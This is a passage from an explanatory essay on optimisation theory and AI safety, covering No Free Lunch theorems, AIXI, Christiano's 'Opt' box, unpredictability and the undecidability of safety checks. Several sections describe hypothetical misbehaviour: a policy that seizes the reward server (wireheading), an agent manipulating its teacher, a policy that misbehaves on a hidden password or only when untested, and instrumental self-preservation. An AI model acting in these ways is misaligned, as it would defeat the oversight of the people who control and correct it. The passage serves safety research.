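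Igel and Toussaint have a better argument that the sets of functions met in practice are not closed under permutation. Real options usually have neighbours, and neighbours usually have similar scores. Suppose two of the courier's routes are neighbours if they differ in one road, and that changing one road alters the time by at most 5 minutes, while the quickest and slowest routes are 40 minutes apart. If the set of possible functions were closed under permutation, it would include one where the quickest and slowest routes were neighbours, which would break the 5-minute limit. So any limit of this kind on the difference between neighbours means that the set isn't closed. A limit on the number of local optima (options better than all their neighbours) has the same effect. With ten choices between two roads there can be as many as 512 local optima, but few people would expect that in real traffic,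 since every route would have to be either better or worse than all its neighbours.

Igel and Toussaint say that breaking the condition allows only a "Free Appetizer". Some method will then do better than others by some measure, but nothing yet shows which method or how much better. Wolpert and Macready take the stricter view that the existence of structure doesn't justify choosing a particular method unless the person choosing knows what the structure is and the method uses it. They support this with further theorems showing that all methods also perform equally when averaged over possible distributions of problems. Someone who says only that the world must have some pattern is like someone who knows that the three-point function is either non-decreasing or non-increasing, but not which, and so has no reason to start at one end rather than the other.

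*From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) makes a similar point. The theorem does not apply to continuous functions, but they vary so much that knowing a function is continuous gives little guidance on how to search it. The paper recommends describing much narrower classes of problem and designing methods for each.

Search can be much faster when the function is known to belong to a narrow class. Suppose the courier has fifty customers, and the time for each leg depends only on the road the van takes on that leg and the road it took on the previous one. There are about $10^{15}$ routes, but 100 numbers describe the whole function, so the courier can time 100 well-chosen routes and work out the time of every other. A simple calculation along the chain of customers then finds the fastest route, whereas exhaustive search would take decades.

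This function is a sum of terms that each depend on two choices. Müller (2025), in *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions*, studied all functions of this form, including those where choices that aren't neighbours interact. He proved that a free lunch exists for this class, but that optimising its members is in general as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The chain of customers is one of the easy cases. So some methods can do better than others on a class of problems that is still very difficult for all of them.

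### A prior that favours simple functions

A single assumption might be weak enough to fit nearly every problem and still strong enough to help a search method. The obvious candidate is that simple functions are more likely than complicated ones. The uniform average is far from this assumption, because it weights all functions equally and almost all of them, like almost all long strings, have no short description.

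Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, worked out what the assumption achieves. They gave each function a probability proportional to

$$2^{-K(f)}$$

where $K(f)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program) in bits. Each extra bit halves the probability. This is roughly the distribution one would get by feeding coin flips to a computer as a program, and Everitt and colleagues think it suits someone who assumes only that some program generated the function. (AIXI uses a prior of the same kind, and its performance depends on it.)

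There is a free lunch under this distribution if the set of options is large enough. Consider functions that are 1 at a single option, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. If the needle is the first option on the list, a short program can describe the function however long the list is. If the needle is an option with no special features, the program has to include its position, which takes about $\log_2 |X|$ bits. The two functions are rearrangements of each other but have different probabilities, so the theorem's condition fails. A searcher should first try the options that are easy to describe.

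The advantage is small. Everitt and colleagues proved that the average number of queries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of options, whichever method one uses. For methods that a computer can run, the proof constructs a worst case using a program that simulates the method on every possible function and outputs one on which the method finds the maximum only on its last query. This program is only a little longer than the method itself, so the function it outputs is fairly simple, and the prior gives that function a probability above a fixed minimum however many options there are.

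Needle functions prevent even methods that no computer can run from doing better in this respect. Each needle function is fairly simple, so the prior gives the group a fixed minimum share of the probability. If the needle is equally likely to be at any position, every method needs $(|X|+1)/2$ queries on average to find it.

The fixed shares can be extremely small. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, the worst-case argument gives a share of about $2^{-100}$. With $2^{50}$ routes, it would prove only that the search takes at least $2^{-50}$ queries on average, which is no restriction. Everitt and colleagues caution against being too gloomy about the result and say that methods may still differ substantially.

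A simple function can be hard to optimise. In predicting sequences, preferring simplicity is in a certain sense the best possible strategy. But someone who predicted 0 for every option of a needle function would be wrong only about the option that an optimiser is looking for. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the theory needs some other measure of how hard a function is to optimise, and they didn't yet know what it should be.

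### The argument against general intelligence

In December 2025 the theorem became part of a public dispute. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they have too little memory to search the tree of possible moves.

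Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the theorem's practical point that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he thought brains and large AI models were approximately Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Because human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, he also thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly.

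In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue against the term. They answer Hassabis by granting, for the sake of argument, that a brain is roughly a Turing machine. But they argue that with finite memory, time and attention, it can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible functions, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. This seems right as far as it goes. Even exhaustive search succeeds eventually, so what a machine could learn with unlimited resources shows little about how many queries it needs.

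Goldfeder and colleagues then sort the published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how they fail. Definitions that cover every task are infeasible because of the No Free Lunch theorem. Definitions based on what humans can do, or on work that people will pay for, may be feasible, but they think these shouldn't use the word "general". The theorem is therefore an objection only to the broadest definitions. It concerns an average in which every function counts equally, so a definition that gave more weight to simpler tasks would fall outside it, although the result on needle functions suggests that the extra weight might not help much.

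Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should outperform it. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at proteins than one that folds only proteins, and they cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on protein structure. Their argument is separate from the No Free Lunch theorem, which concerns the number of queries and leaves out energy and computation. The argument also assumes that what a system learns for one task is of little use for another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure, and can harm it when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens.

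The usual reply to such arguments is that the world is structured. A physical process that heats one pipe heats another in the same way, and someone who has learned arithmetic can use it for rents as well as for bridges. A system that learned these regularities could be good at a very wide range of real tasks while doing no better than chance when averaged over all possible functions. Wolpert and Macready's warning still applies, because the world's regularities don't help a system that hasn't learned the right ones. Training on large amounts of data is supposed to teach it those.

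A second reply is that the argument would also rule out human competence. Averaged over all functions, a human engineer is no better at search than a random procedure, yet humanity is competent across medicine, mathematics and plumbing. So the theorems don't show that a machine can't be.

Goldfeder and colleagues agree that humans aren't general, but reply that humans are useful anyway. This preserves their objection to the word "general", but it gives up any claim that the theorem limits what AI can do in practice. They also propose a goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could learn useful tasks that humans can't. Such a system would alarm anyone who worries about AGI, whatever it was called. Most of the dispute involving the theorem is about terminology, and the rest is about how much different real tasks have in common.

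### What follows for risk

The theorem does not limit how capable an AI system could become, because it constrains performance averaged over all functions, not over the problems that occur. Nearly all of those functions are patternless tables of numbers that nobody will ever want to maximise. A system can be far better than people on every problem that comes up and still have the same average, because it does worse on those tables.

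Wolpert and Macready describe a possible case in which one method beats another by a wide margin on a few functions and loses to it only slightly on a great many. When the number of functions has 1,821 digits, each of those losses can be extremely small.

The theorem would protect people from a dangerous system only if the problems the system needed to solve looked like random tables. Humans already do much better than chance at finding flaws in software and persuading people to hand over money, so these problems have regularities that a machine could learn too.

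The theorem implies that an optimiser can do well on real problems only if its assumptions fit them or it can try a large share of the options. The assumptions may come from a programmer, training data or what the system has already observed. Where they fit badly, the optimiser may do worse than random search, so a system that is very capable in familiar conditions can still fail in unfamiliar ones.

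Some problems are also hard for every search method. A lock that either opens or stays shut is a needle function, and if its 10,000 combinations are all equally likely, no method can open it in fewer than about 5,000 tries on average. This limit assumes that the agent can learn about the code only by trying combinations. But an agent might instead look for worn buttons, ask the owner for the code, or remove the hinges. The theorem doesn't limit these approaches because they change the problem, and a more capable agent will probably think of more of them.

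None of this affects whether the objective matches the intended goal. Better assumptions about roads and traffic help an optimiser find the quickest route sooner, even when that route goes past the school.

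## AIXI and the function-maximising box: two ideal optimisers

The courier's firm knows its roads and can score any route before the van leaves, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn what its actions do while it is being scored on them. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that does this as well as possible on average, given unlimited computation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later described a simpler ideal, a box that needs little computation to find the maximum of any function. Neither exists, but both let researchers ask which problems would remain if search were no longer hard.

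### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, for example, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). AIXI maximises the total reward up to cycle $m$, the end of its lifetime. At the start, it assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment.

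It considers every such program and favours simplicity much as Everitt and colleagues did, with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a program of $\ell$ bits. After every cycle AIXI discards the programs that would have produced different observations or rewards. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the programs that remain, on the assumption that it will choose all its later actions in the same way:

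$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program $q$. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a given history. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next.

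Suppose the van has one trip left, and three programs match everything observed so far. One is 10 bits long and the other two are 12 bits each, so their shares of the total weight are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All three predict a reward of 0.6 on the left road. On the right road, the 10-bit program predicts 0.5 and the others predict 1. The expected reward is 0.6 on the left and about 0.67 on the right, so AIXI turns right, although the most likely program predicts more reward on the left.

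The formula also determines how much AIXI explores. With one trip left, the right road is worth taking only if the two longer programs have a combined probability above 20%. With 100 trips left, AIXI could try the right road once and go back if the reward was only 0.5, so a probability of about 1 in 400 is enough.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, state exactly what is optimal about this. No other agent has a higher expected total reward when one averages over all computable environments with these weights. In any particular environment another agent may do better. (The No Free Lunch theorems don't make all agents equal here, because the average isn't uniform.)

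AIXI's user gives it a goal by sending numerical rewards. Its objective is the sum of the rewards it receives, so how well that objective matches the intended goal depends on whatever sends them.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To calculate the weights exactly, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the history. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them (Turing's halting problem). A computer could run all the programs side by side and add each program's weight once it reproduced the history. The total would rise towards the right value, but the computer could never calculate how much was missing.

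Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody would know when it had. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the usual version, with an infinite horizon, is not even limit-computable. One reason is that actions can tie. If the estimated values of two actions agree to more and more decimal places, a program can't determine whether they are equal or will differ later. The other reason is that the usual definition of long-run value conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by defining value one step at a time and accepting any action within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit-computable, which they regard as the minimum for an ideal meant to guide practical research.

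Cruder approximations of AIXI can be run. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models. It learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text approximates the predictive half of AIXI with limited resources, but they call the case for this incomplete.

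### When the universal machine is badly chosen

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes the shortest description of anything by at most a constant. In prediction, the switch does limited harm because it also changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Hutter's earlier paper, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called AIXI a theory "without adjustable parameters".

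Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for an agent that acts, the choice of machine can be ruinous. Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always turn left", and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be the ordinary weighted mixture of environments. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves just like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once it departs from $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new mixture is

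$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

It still counts as universal, because every computable environment has some positive weight.

While the agent keeps turning left, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can change the share of $\nu$, which stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99% if $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Leike and Hutter scale the value of any future to lie between 0 and 1, so turning right is worth at most $0.01/1.01$, slightly less than 0.01. If turning left is worth 0.02, the agent will turn left every time, even if the right-hand road would have given it 1. A long future made exploration worthwhile in the earlier example, but it doesn't here, because the agent expects to lose everything that future offers if it makes a single wrong turn.

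For instance, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep following a policy that gets one bit in three right, when random guessing would get half. An agent that cared only about its next reward would not keep following it, since it would be "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it" (Leike and Hutter).

They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so no action changes what the agent expects to happen, and every policy is optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from taking any actions.

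These constructions undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring intelligence by average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same machine as the measure, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a different one. An agent that does nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. Another claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

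Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their examples unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. One could require that a natural machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short translators. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction is also fairly short for a simple policy such as "always turn left". One would also still have to choose the reference machine.

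Forcing the agent to explore is a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from those it considers possible and acts for a while as if that one were real. Exploring is risky because some of the agent's fears are justified. BayesExp, an exploring agent designed by Tor Lattimore, approaches the best achievable reward on average whichever machine it uses, but to do this it has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can even meet this standard by falling into an inescapable trap, since no policy would do any better from then on.

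### A box that returns the argmax

Paul Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, supposes that someone has a magic box called Opt. It accepts any program $U$ that gives a score to each string of $n$ bits, and it returns the highest-scoring string:

$$\text{Opt}(U) = \arg\max_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} U(x)$$

The box takes only $n$ times as long as running $U$ once, whereas exhaustive search takes $2^n$ times as long. For $n = 40$, at a million evaluations a second, the box would take 40 microseconds, while exhaustive search would need about 1.1 trillion evaluations and take nearly 13 days. Each additional bit would add a microsecond to the box's time and double the time for exhaustive search. A string of bits can also encode a program, so the box could write software for any task whose results another program can score.

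Nobody knows how to build such a box. If it worked on every program, any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check would be easy to solve, which would settle whether P equals NP. But nobody has proved that naive search is the fastest possible method. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each said in October 2026 that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, under which some problems require trying nearly every possible answer. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that OpenAI's claimed method is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it would leave P versus NP open. Outside experts had not yet confirmed the proof. Even if the proof holds, the method is far from needing only $n$ evaluations for every program.

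### Two calls and a reward channel

Christiano uses the box to define a simple unaligned agent. Its builders first collect data from many sensors, including a reward channel. One call to the box finds a program $M$ that predicts the data well, which serves as a world model. Another call finds a policy $\pi$ that gets a high reward when it interacts with $M$:

$$M = \text{Opt}\big(\text{accuracy of predictions}\big), \qquad \pi = \text{Opt}\big(\text{reward when run in } M\big)$$

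If a policy takes a million bits to write down, finding the best one takes about a million simulated runs. Exhaustive search would take a number of runs with more than 300,000 digits. The agent is cruder than AIXI because it plans with a single world model. On the van's last trip, it might have kept only the 10-bit program and turned left.

Suppose the firm's server sends a reward of 1 on each day when every customer confirms a delivery, and honest work achieves this nine days in ten. The builders chose $M$ for predicting these rewards, which are a proxy for satisfied customers. If $M$ is accurate enough, it also predicts that a policy which takes over the server can send itself a 1 every day. Suppose the takeover requires ten days of neglected deliveries, which earn no reward. Over 50 days, honest work earns 45 on average and the takeover earns 40, but over a year the totals are 328.5 and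 355. The policy search returns the policy with the higher score, so it returns the takeover if the period is longer than 100 days.

A better-guarded server would take longer to capture, but with a long enough horizon the attempt could still pay. Christiano's worry is about an agent with a long horizon and a channel that is hard to influence, which may become good at acquiring influence in general as a way to get its reward. (Many objectives reward gaining influence, whether or not they involve a reward channel.)

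Tampering of this kind is called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from exploiting a reward function that works as specified but captures its designers' intention poorly. A better reward function would help with that problem but not with wireheading, because a wireheading agent controls the measurement. The remedy for wireheading has to be a design that prevents the agent from gaining that control.

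Hutter discussed the same possibility for a robot run by AIXI. He thought it would probably not "take drugs" by hacking its reward system, because it would die and lose its long-term reward. He also listed manipulating or threatening its teacher as a way to get more reward. His argument about drugs covers only tampering that harms the agent, and an agent that secured a power supply first might lose no reward. AIXI could also misjudge the harm. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that assumes it is outside its environment and that nothing there can overwrite its policy. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses contains an exact copy of it.

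### What an aligned rival may cost

Christiano wants a rival that acquires influence as effectively as $\pi$ but uses it to give people security and the resources to grow wiser, and stays responsive to their instructions. It also has to be nearly as cheap as $\pi$, so it has to use the box too. Ideally, its proportional extra cost would shrink towards zero as the models became more complex, and at worst it would be a constant factor. If safety costs much more than that, developers who skip it will get more capable systems for the same money, and the others will be under pressure to copy them.

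A commenter, Wei Dai, suggested first looking for an aligned design with no limit on computation, since failing to find even that would be informative. Christiano was willing to allow a polynomial slowdown, but thought that dropping the limit made it unclear what would count as a solution, such as whether it would be enough to imitate a human and run the imitation fast.

Christiano's own tentative plan is to use the box to find another policy, $\pi^+$, that answers questions using everything $\pi$ "knows". People could then ask $\pi^+$ what to do and benefit from whatever makes $\pi$ effective. The plan still needs an objective that rewards good answers and an argument that a suitable $\pi^+$ is only slightly more complicated than $\pi$. The box returns a high-scoring string of bits with no explanation of why it scores well. Christiano admits that "everything $\pi$ knows" is a slippery phrase.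 He means roughly what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning that $\pi$ gets a high reward, and somebody would have to turn that into a score.

For machine learning, Christiano usually had iterated amplification in mind, a different method in which the current version of a system helps people judge the next. This suits gradient descent because the current policy at each step can help define the objective for the next. The box returns the argmax directly, so there is no partly trained policy to help. A designer could produce an intermediate policy with an extra call, but a long series of full-sized calls would cost far more than the two-call agent. Christiano noted that the cost could be reduced by having copies of a policy half as long oversee each policy. The lengths then add up to $n + n/2 + n/4 + \cdots$, which is less than $2n$, so the whole series costs about twice as much as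 the last call. He still thought a solution was more likely to avoid amplification.

Amplification has problems even where intermediate versions exist. Wei Dai asked how one would know that an update that made the system better at its task hadn't made it a worse judge. Christiano suggested training on both, for example half on the task and half on the questions that come up in judging it, but acknowledged that these questions keep changing as the system changes.

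### Searching for a good worst case

Given a fixed policy and a program that rates how badly the policy behaves on an input, one call to the box finds the input on which the policy behaves worst. For 40-bit inputs, this takes 40 evaluations.

A designer would like a policy whose worst case is good. The score of a policy would then be its behaviour on its worst input, and finding that input is itself a search. To use the box for this search, the scoring program would have to call it, but the box only accepts ordinary programs, which cannot do so. If the scoring program checked every input instead, 40-bit policies and 40-bit inputs would require $40 \times 2^{40}$ checks, or about 17 months at a million a second. If it could call the box, the total would be 1,600 checks.

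A commenter named Buck stated the limit in terms of complexity theory. The box answers questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that...?", where a given $x$ is easy to check. These questions form the class NP, so the box is an NP oracle. "Is there a policy such that for every input...?" has a second quantifier, which puts it in $\Sigma_2 P$, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Christiano agreed with Wei Dai that amplification, and debate between AI systems, also correspond to levels above NP.

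The box allows a weaker guarantee. As Buck pointed out, one can find a policy by other means, use the box to search for an input on which it behaves badly, and refuse to run the policy if such an input exists. In the worst case this system does nothing, which is safer than doing something terrible but may be useless. One could add the bad input to the objective and search again, which takes more calls to the box. Each repair might leave another bad input, as with the patches in Yudkowsky's story, and there is no guarantee that a few rounds will be enough.

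Wei Dai applied the same complexity classes to alignment research itself. Finding a flaw in a proposed design is like an NP problem, designing an aligned AI is like a $\Sigma_2 P$ problem, and showing that no design could work is at least as hard. Similarly, in cryptography, one researcher can find a flaw in a cipher, but designing a fast and secure one takes a contest involving the whole field, and nobody knows how to prove that no cipher faster than some limit can be secure. This counts against Christiano's hope that, if aligning the box is impossible, a clear argument will show why. Christiano replied that impossible design problems often do have such an argument, but accepted that this one might not.

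### Policies with optimisers inside

The box might return a policy that is itself an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. A commenter named Ofer objected that any solution in which Opt outputs a program has to deal with this problem, and that doing so seemed very hard. Christiano answered that if one can test whether a program behaves badly on a given input, the box can search for any input where the program does.

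This reply is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a policy behaves well until it reads a particular 40-bit password. A random test has less than one chance in a trillion of hitting the password, but the box would find it in 40 evaluations. Ofer was concerned about deception, where a policy behaves differently because it is being tested. Christiano said a policy is fine if it behaves well on every input, whatever its reasons, and one that behaves badly on some input will be caught.

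Ofer then asked whether anyone could write a single program that recognises bad behaviour on every input. If only human researchers can judge it, the box has nothing to maximise. Christiano hoped to get such a program mostly by using the box again, or by having the original call return a policy together with useful auxiliary functions. He added that without a test the designer would already have a problem with the outer objective. That seems right, but it means the search for bad inputs depends on solving much of the original problem. For example, a test that accepted a captured server would pass the takeover policy on every input.

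Christiano thought that a proof that the box can't be aligned would be only slightly bad news for machine learning, because gradient descent may be easier to align. The Alignment Research Center, which he later founded, now hopes to use the training process. One of its researchers describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as it appears in the model, and use that structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then optimise the model against that estimate. The plan requires a description of the inputs the model is likely to receive, and it aims for a low probability of catastrophe rather than good behaviour on every input.

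## What can be predicted about an optimiser stronger than its user

Nobody can say in advance which string Christiano's box will return, only that no other string will score higher. Similarly, a weak chess player who faces a strong one can predict fairly confidently that he will lose, but he can't predict every move his opponent will make. If he could, he could make those moves himself and would play just as well.

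### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone thinking about a more capable agent becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of how they will turn out. Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about superhuman intelligence and received a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The article's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not have picked its moves themselves, but they knew it would steer the game towards positions in which it won.

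The article contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Suppose there are 20 legal moves, and a weak player with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those odds, so he makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but he expects very different games. If 3 of the 20 moves are good on each turn, RandomBlue has a 15% chance of finding one, and about a 6 in a billion chance of doing so ten times in a row. Deep Blue will probably find one every time. The weak player can predict this even though he can't calculate everything that follows from each move and so doesn't know which 3 are good. He can also infer that a strange move by Deep Blue probably has a point he missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

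This doesn't happen in very simple domains. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can surprise them with better play.

A user can confidently predict only the parts of the outcome that the objective measures. In chess that is enough, because winning is both the program's objective and the only thing the spectators care about. Usually, though, people also care about things the objective leaves out. A courier firm can predict that a good optimiser will return a quick route, but not whether the route will go past a school.

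### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His argument is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

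At most, this rules out predicting every decision. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. The argument also assumes that the person has no help from a machine, a qualification that Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states explicitly. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted a move by running a second copy of the program on the same position, without becoming better at chess. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that people can often predict a process in outline without following its details, as they predict physical processes without knowing anything about the individual atoms.

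A system can also be unpredictable without being smarter than its user. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an AI that is less competent than a human overall might still surprise people if it searches a part of the search space that they find difficult. So unpredictable behaviour isn't good evidence of superior ability, and a weak optimiser may need supervision too.

People can judge a plan that they could not have predicted. A player who would never have found a checkmate in four moves can check it once he sees it, and a dispatcher can usefully read the route before the van leaves. The harder case, which Yampolskiy takes from Arbital, is an agent that knows facts people don't and uses them in strategies that people would not recognise as successful. For example, a tenth-century general would have been unable to judge the plans for a radio.

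A user can have a guarantee that an optimiser will never take a certain kind of action without being able to predict what it will do. If a chess server rejects illegal moves, its owner knows that Deep Blue will never make one, however little he knows about which moves it will make. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though he accepts that people can still aim for safer AI. Ruling out guarantees against harm requires a separate argument, and several authors have looked for one in the theory of computation.

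### Why no test works on every program

Rice's theorem (1953) covers properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contrasts this with testing whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can do by counting. Safety depends on behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

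Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove the result directly for harm. (A journal version appeared in 2021.) They generously assume that somebody has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language. Suppose there were also a program called Harm that took any program with its input, always finished, and correctly reported whether running it would harm people. One could then write a second program:

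1. Run program $T$ on input $I$, cut off from the outside world.
2. If that ever finishes, do something that harms people.

The first step can't hurt anyone, so the program is harmful if and only if $T$ eventually stops. A program that could always tell whether another program is harmful would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do.

For example, suppose $T$ searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. To judge the two-step program correctly, Harm would have to determine whether such a number exists, a question Christian Goldbach raised in 1742. It would also have to answer every other question that can be put in this form. This suggests that the impossibility has little to do with harm.

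The theorem doesn't rule out a weaker test, which returns "safe" only when it finds a proof and otherwise returns "don't know". Such a test can always finish, for example by giving up after an hour. It would return "don't know" for the Goldbach program, and a firm that ran only approved programs would lose nothing it wanted. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently strong formal framework will fail to prove that some safe systems are safe. A verifier must then either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates. A cautious firm would accept missing some, because it needs a certificate only for one system that does the job.

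Alfonseca and colleagues think that restricting designers to programs they can check would be useless for superintelligence. Engineers already do this for safety-critical software such as train scheduling, in a field called formal verification. But a machine that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would, they argue, need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. Their proof therefore assumes that the machine can simulate any other computer.

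Busy beavers show how hard inspection can be. They are the simple idealised computers that write the most symbols before stopping, among those with the same number of states. In 2016, it was still unknown whether about 40 machines with only five states would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, writing individual proofs for the hardest machines. No general procedure can tell whether every program will stop, but people can sometimes settle particular cases. This one took decades, even though the programs would fit on a postcard.

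### Programs built so that people can check them

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but conclude that designers can still guarantee a desired property, because the theorem applies to arbitrary programs and designers don't have to run those. They can start with a finite set of components that provably have the property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems this way, all of which will have the property.

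An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always stops. If its input is $L$ bits long and some program can judge each answer, the question is decidable, because one can test all $2^L$ inputs. In practice, there are usually too many to test. A prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each has $2^{8000}$ possible values, a number with 2,409 digits.

An easier method is to run the judge on every answer the network produces and replace any it rejects with a harmless default, so that the system only gives answers the judge accepts. As Melo and colleagues say, the main difficulty is writing the judge. As with penalties, a strong optimiser will favour whatever the judge wrongly lets through. The paper's worked example is much less demanding. The designer forces an image classifier's output, which should be a probability, to lie between 0 and 1.

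The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop, and even if a judge approves each step, it has not approved the whole series. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward it could earn. They would also limit the final states to about 32 so that human specialists could examine each one. They acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned, but it does mean that a computer could in principle determine whether the system is aligned.

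More recent work has mostly supported the pessimistic side. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that there are computational barriers to checking alignment and statistical barriers to learning it, as well as logical ones. The amount of computation required is probably the more serious objection, as the 2,409-digit number suggests. But the main disagreement is about whether anyone can build a very capable system from parts they can check. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that this is impossible, and Melo and colleagues don't show that it has been done.

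### What most objectives have in common

Predictions about optimisers in general may be easier than guarantees about a particular one. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. People who found it could guess that the cables were there to carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence: some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Critics have replied that this attributes human instincts to machines.

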